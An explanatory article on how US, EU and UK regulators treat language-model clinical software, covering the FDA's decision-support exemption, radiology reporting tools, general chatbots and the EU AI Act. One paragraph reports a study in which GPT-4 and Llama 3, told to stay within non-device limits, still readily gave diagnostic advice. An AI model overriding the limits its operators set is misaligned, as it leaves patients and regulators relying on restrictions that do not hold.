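The FDA may never review much of the language-model software that doctors use. Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify for this exclusion, the software must be for health professionals, work from medical information such as records and guidelines, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. Software that analyzes a medical image doesn't qualify.

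The FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that, under the guidance, the FDA considers whether software supports or replaces a professional's judgment and whether the professional can check the reasons behind a recommendation. The August discussion paper uses some of the same ideas but leaves the January policy unchanged.

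In radiology, whether software is regulated as a medical device depends on its input. A system that drafts a report from an X-ray is a device. A program that writes the report's conclusion from findings a radiologist has dictated may be exempt, because it never analyzes the image. The two programs might use the same language model and produce almost the same paragraph. The exemption has some logic, since the radiologist has looked at the image and knows what she dictated. But the second program can still drop a "no" or turn a possible tumor into a definite one, and regulators may never have seen its error rate.

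The condition about independent review is also hard to apply to a language model. A doctor can check whether a cited guideline exists and supports the model's advice, but not how the model used the patient's details, because its written explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

General chatbots fall outside clearance for another reason, which is that the companies behind them don't generally sell them as diagnostic tools, so they have no medical intended use. They may still do what a medical device does. In a 2025 study, Weissman and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 clinical scenarios and told them to stay within the FDA's limits for software that isn't a device. Both models readily gave advice of the kind that would make a product a device. These are old models, and newer ones may follow such instructions better, but the study shows that an instruction in a prompt is a weak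 substitute for a restriction built into the software.

Patients already arrive at appointments with a chatbot's interpretation of their laboratory results, Medical Economics reports. The August paper doesn't settle which generative products count as devices, a question Covington considers critical for many developers. The AMA has asked Congress to have agencies clarify this question and to ban chatbots from diagnosing mental health conditions without regulatory review, according to HealthcareNOW Radio's *AMA Urges Congress to Strengthen Safeguards for AI Chatbots*.

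### Rules in the EU and the UK

Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs review by a notified body, a private organization that governments authorize to assess devices. The X-ray system would need this review, but a chatbot with no declared medical purpose usually would not, as in the United States.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for AI medical devices that need review by a notified body, including requirements on training data and human oversight, but these do not yet apply. The act already requires developers of general-purpose models, with an exception for some open models, to give technical documentation to companies that build on them. A device company can use this documentation to plan its own tests. The FDA's master file would contain similar information, but developers could choose whether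 to submit one.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software, again by intended purpose. Britain accepts many devices that have passed the European process, so a company may not need a separate British review. Through its AI Airlock program, the MHRA works with manufacturers to find out what evidence is needed for products that existing rules fit poorly. This lets the MHRA learn from real products before it writes general rules, but each trial covers only a few products.
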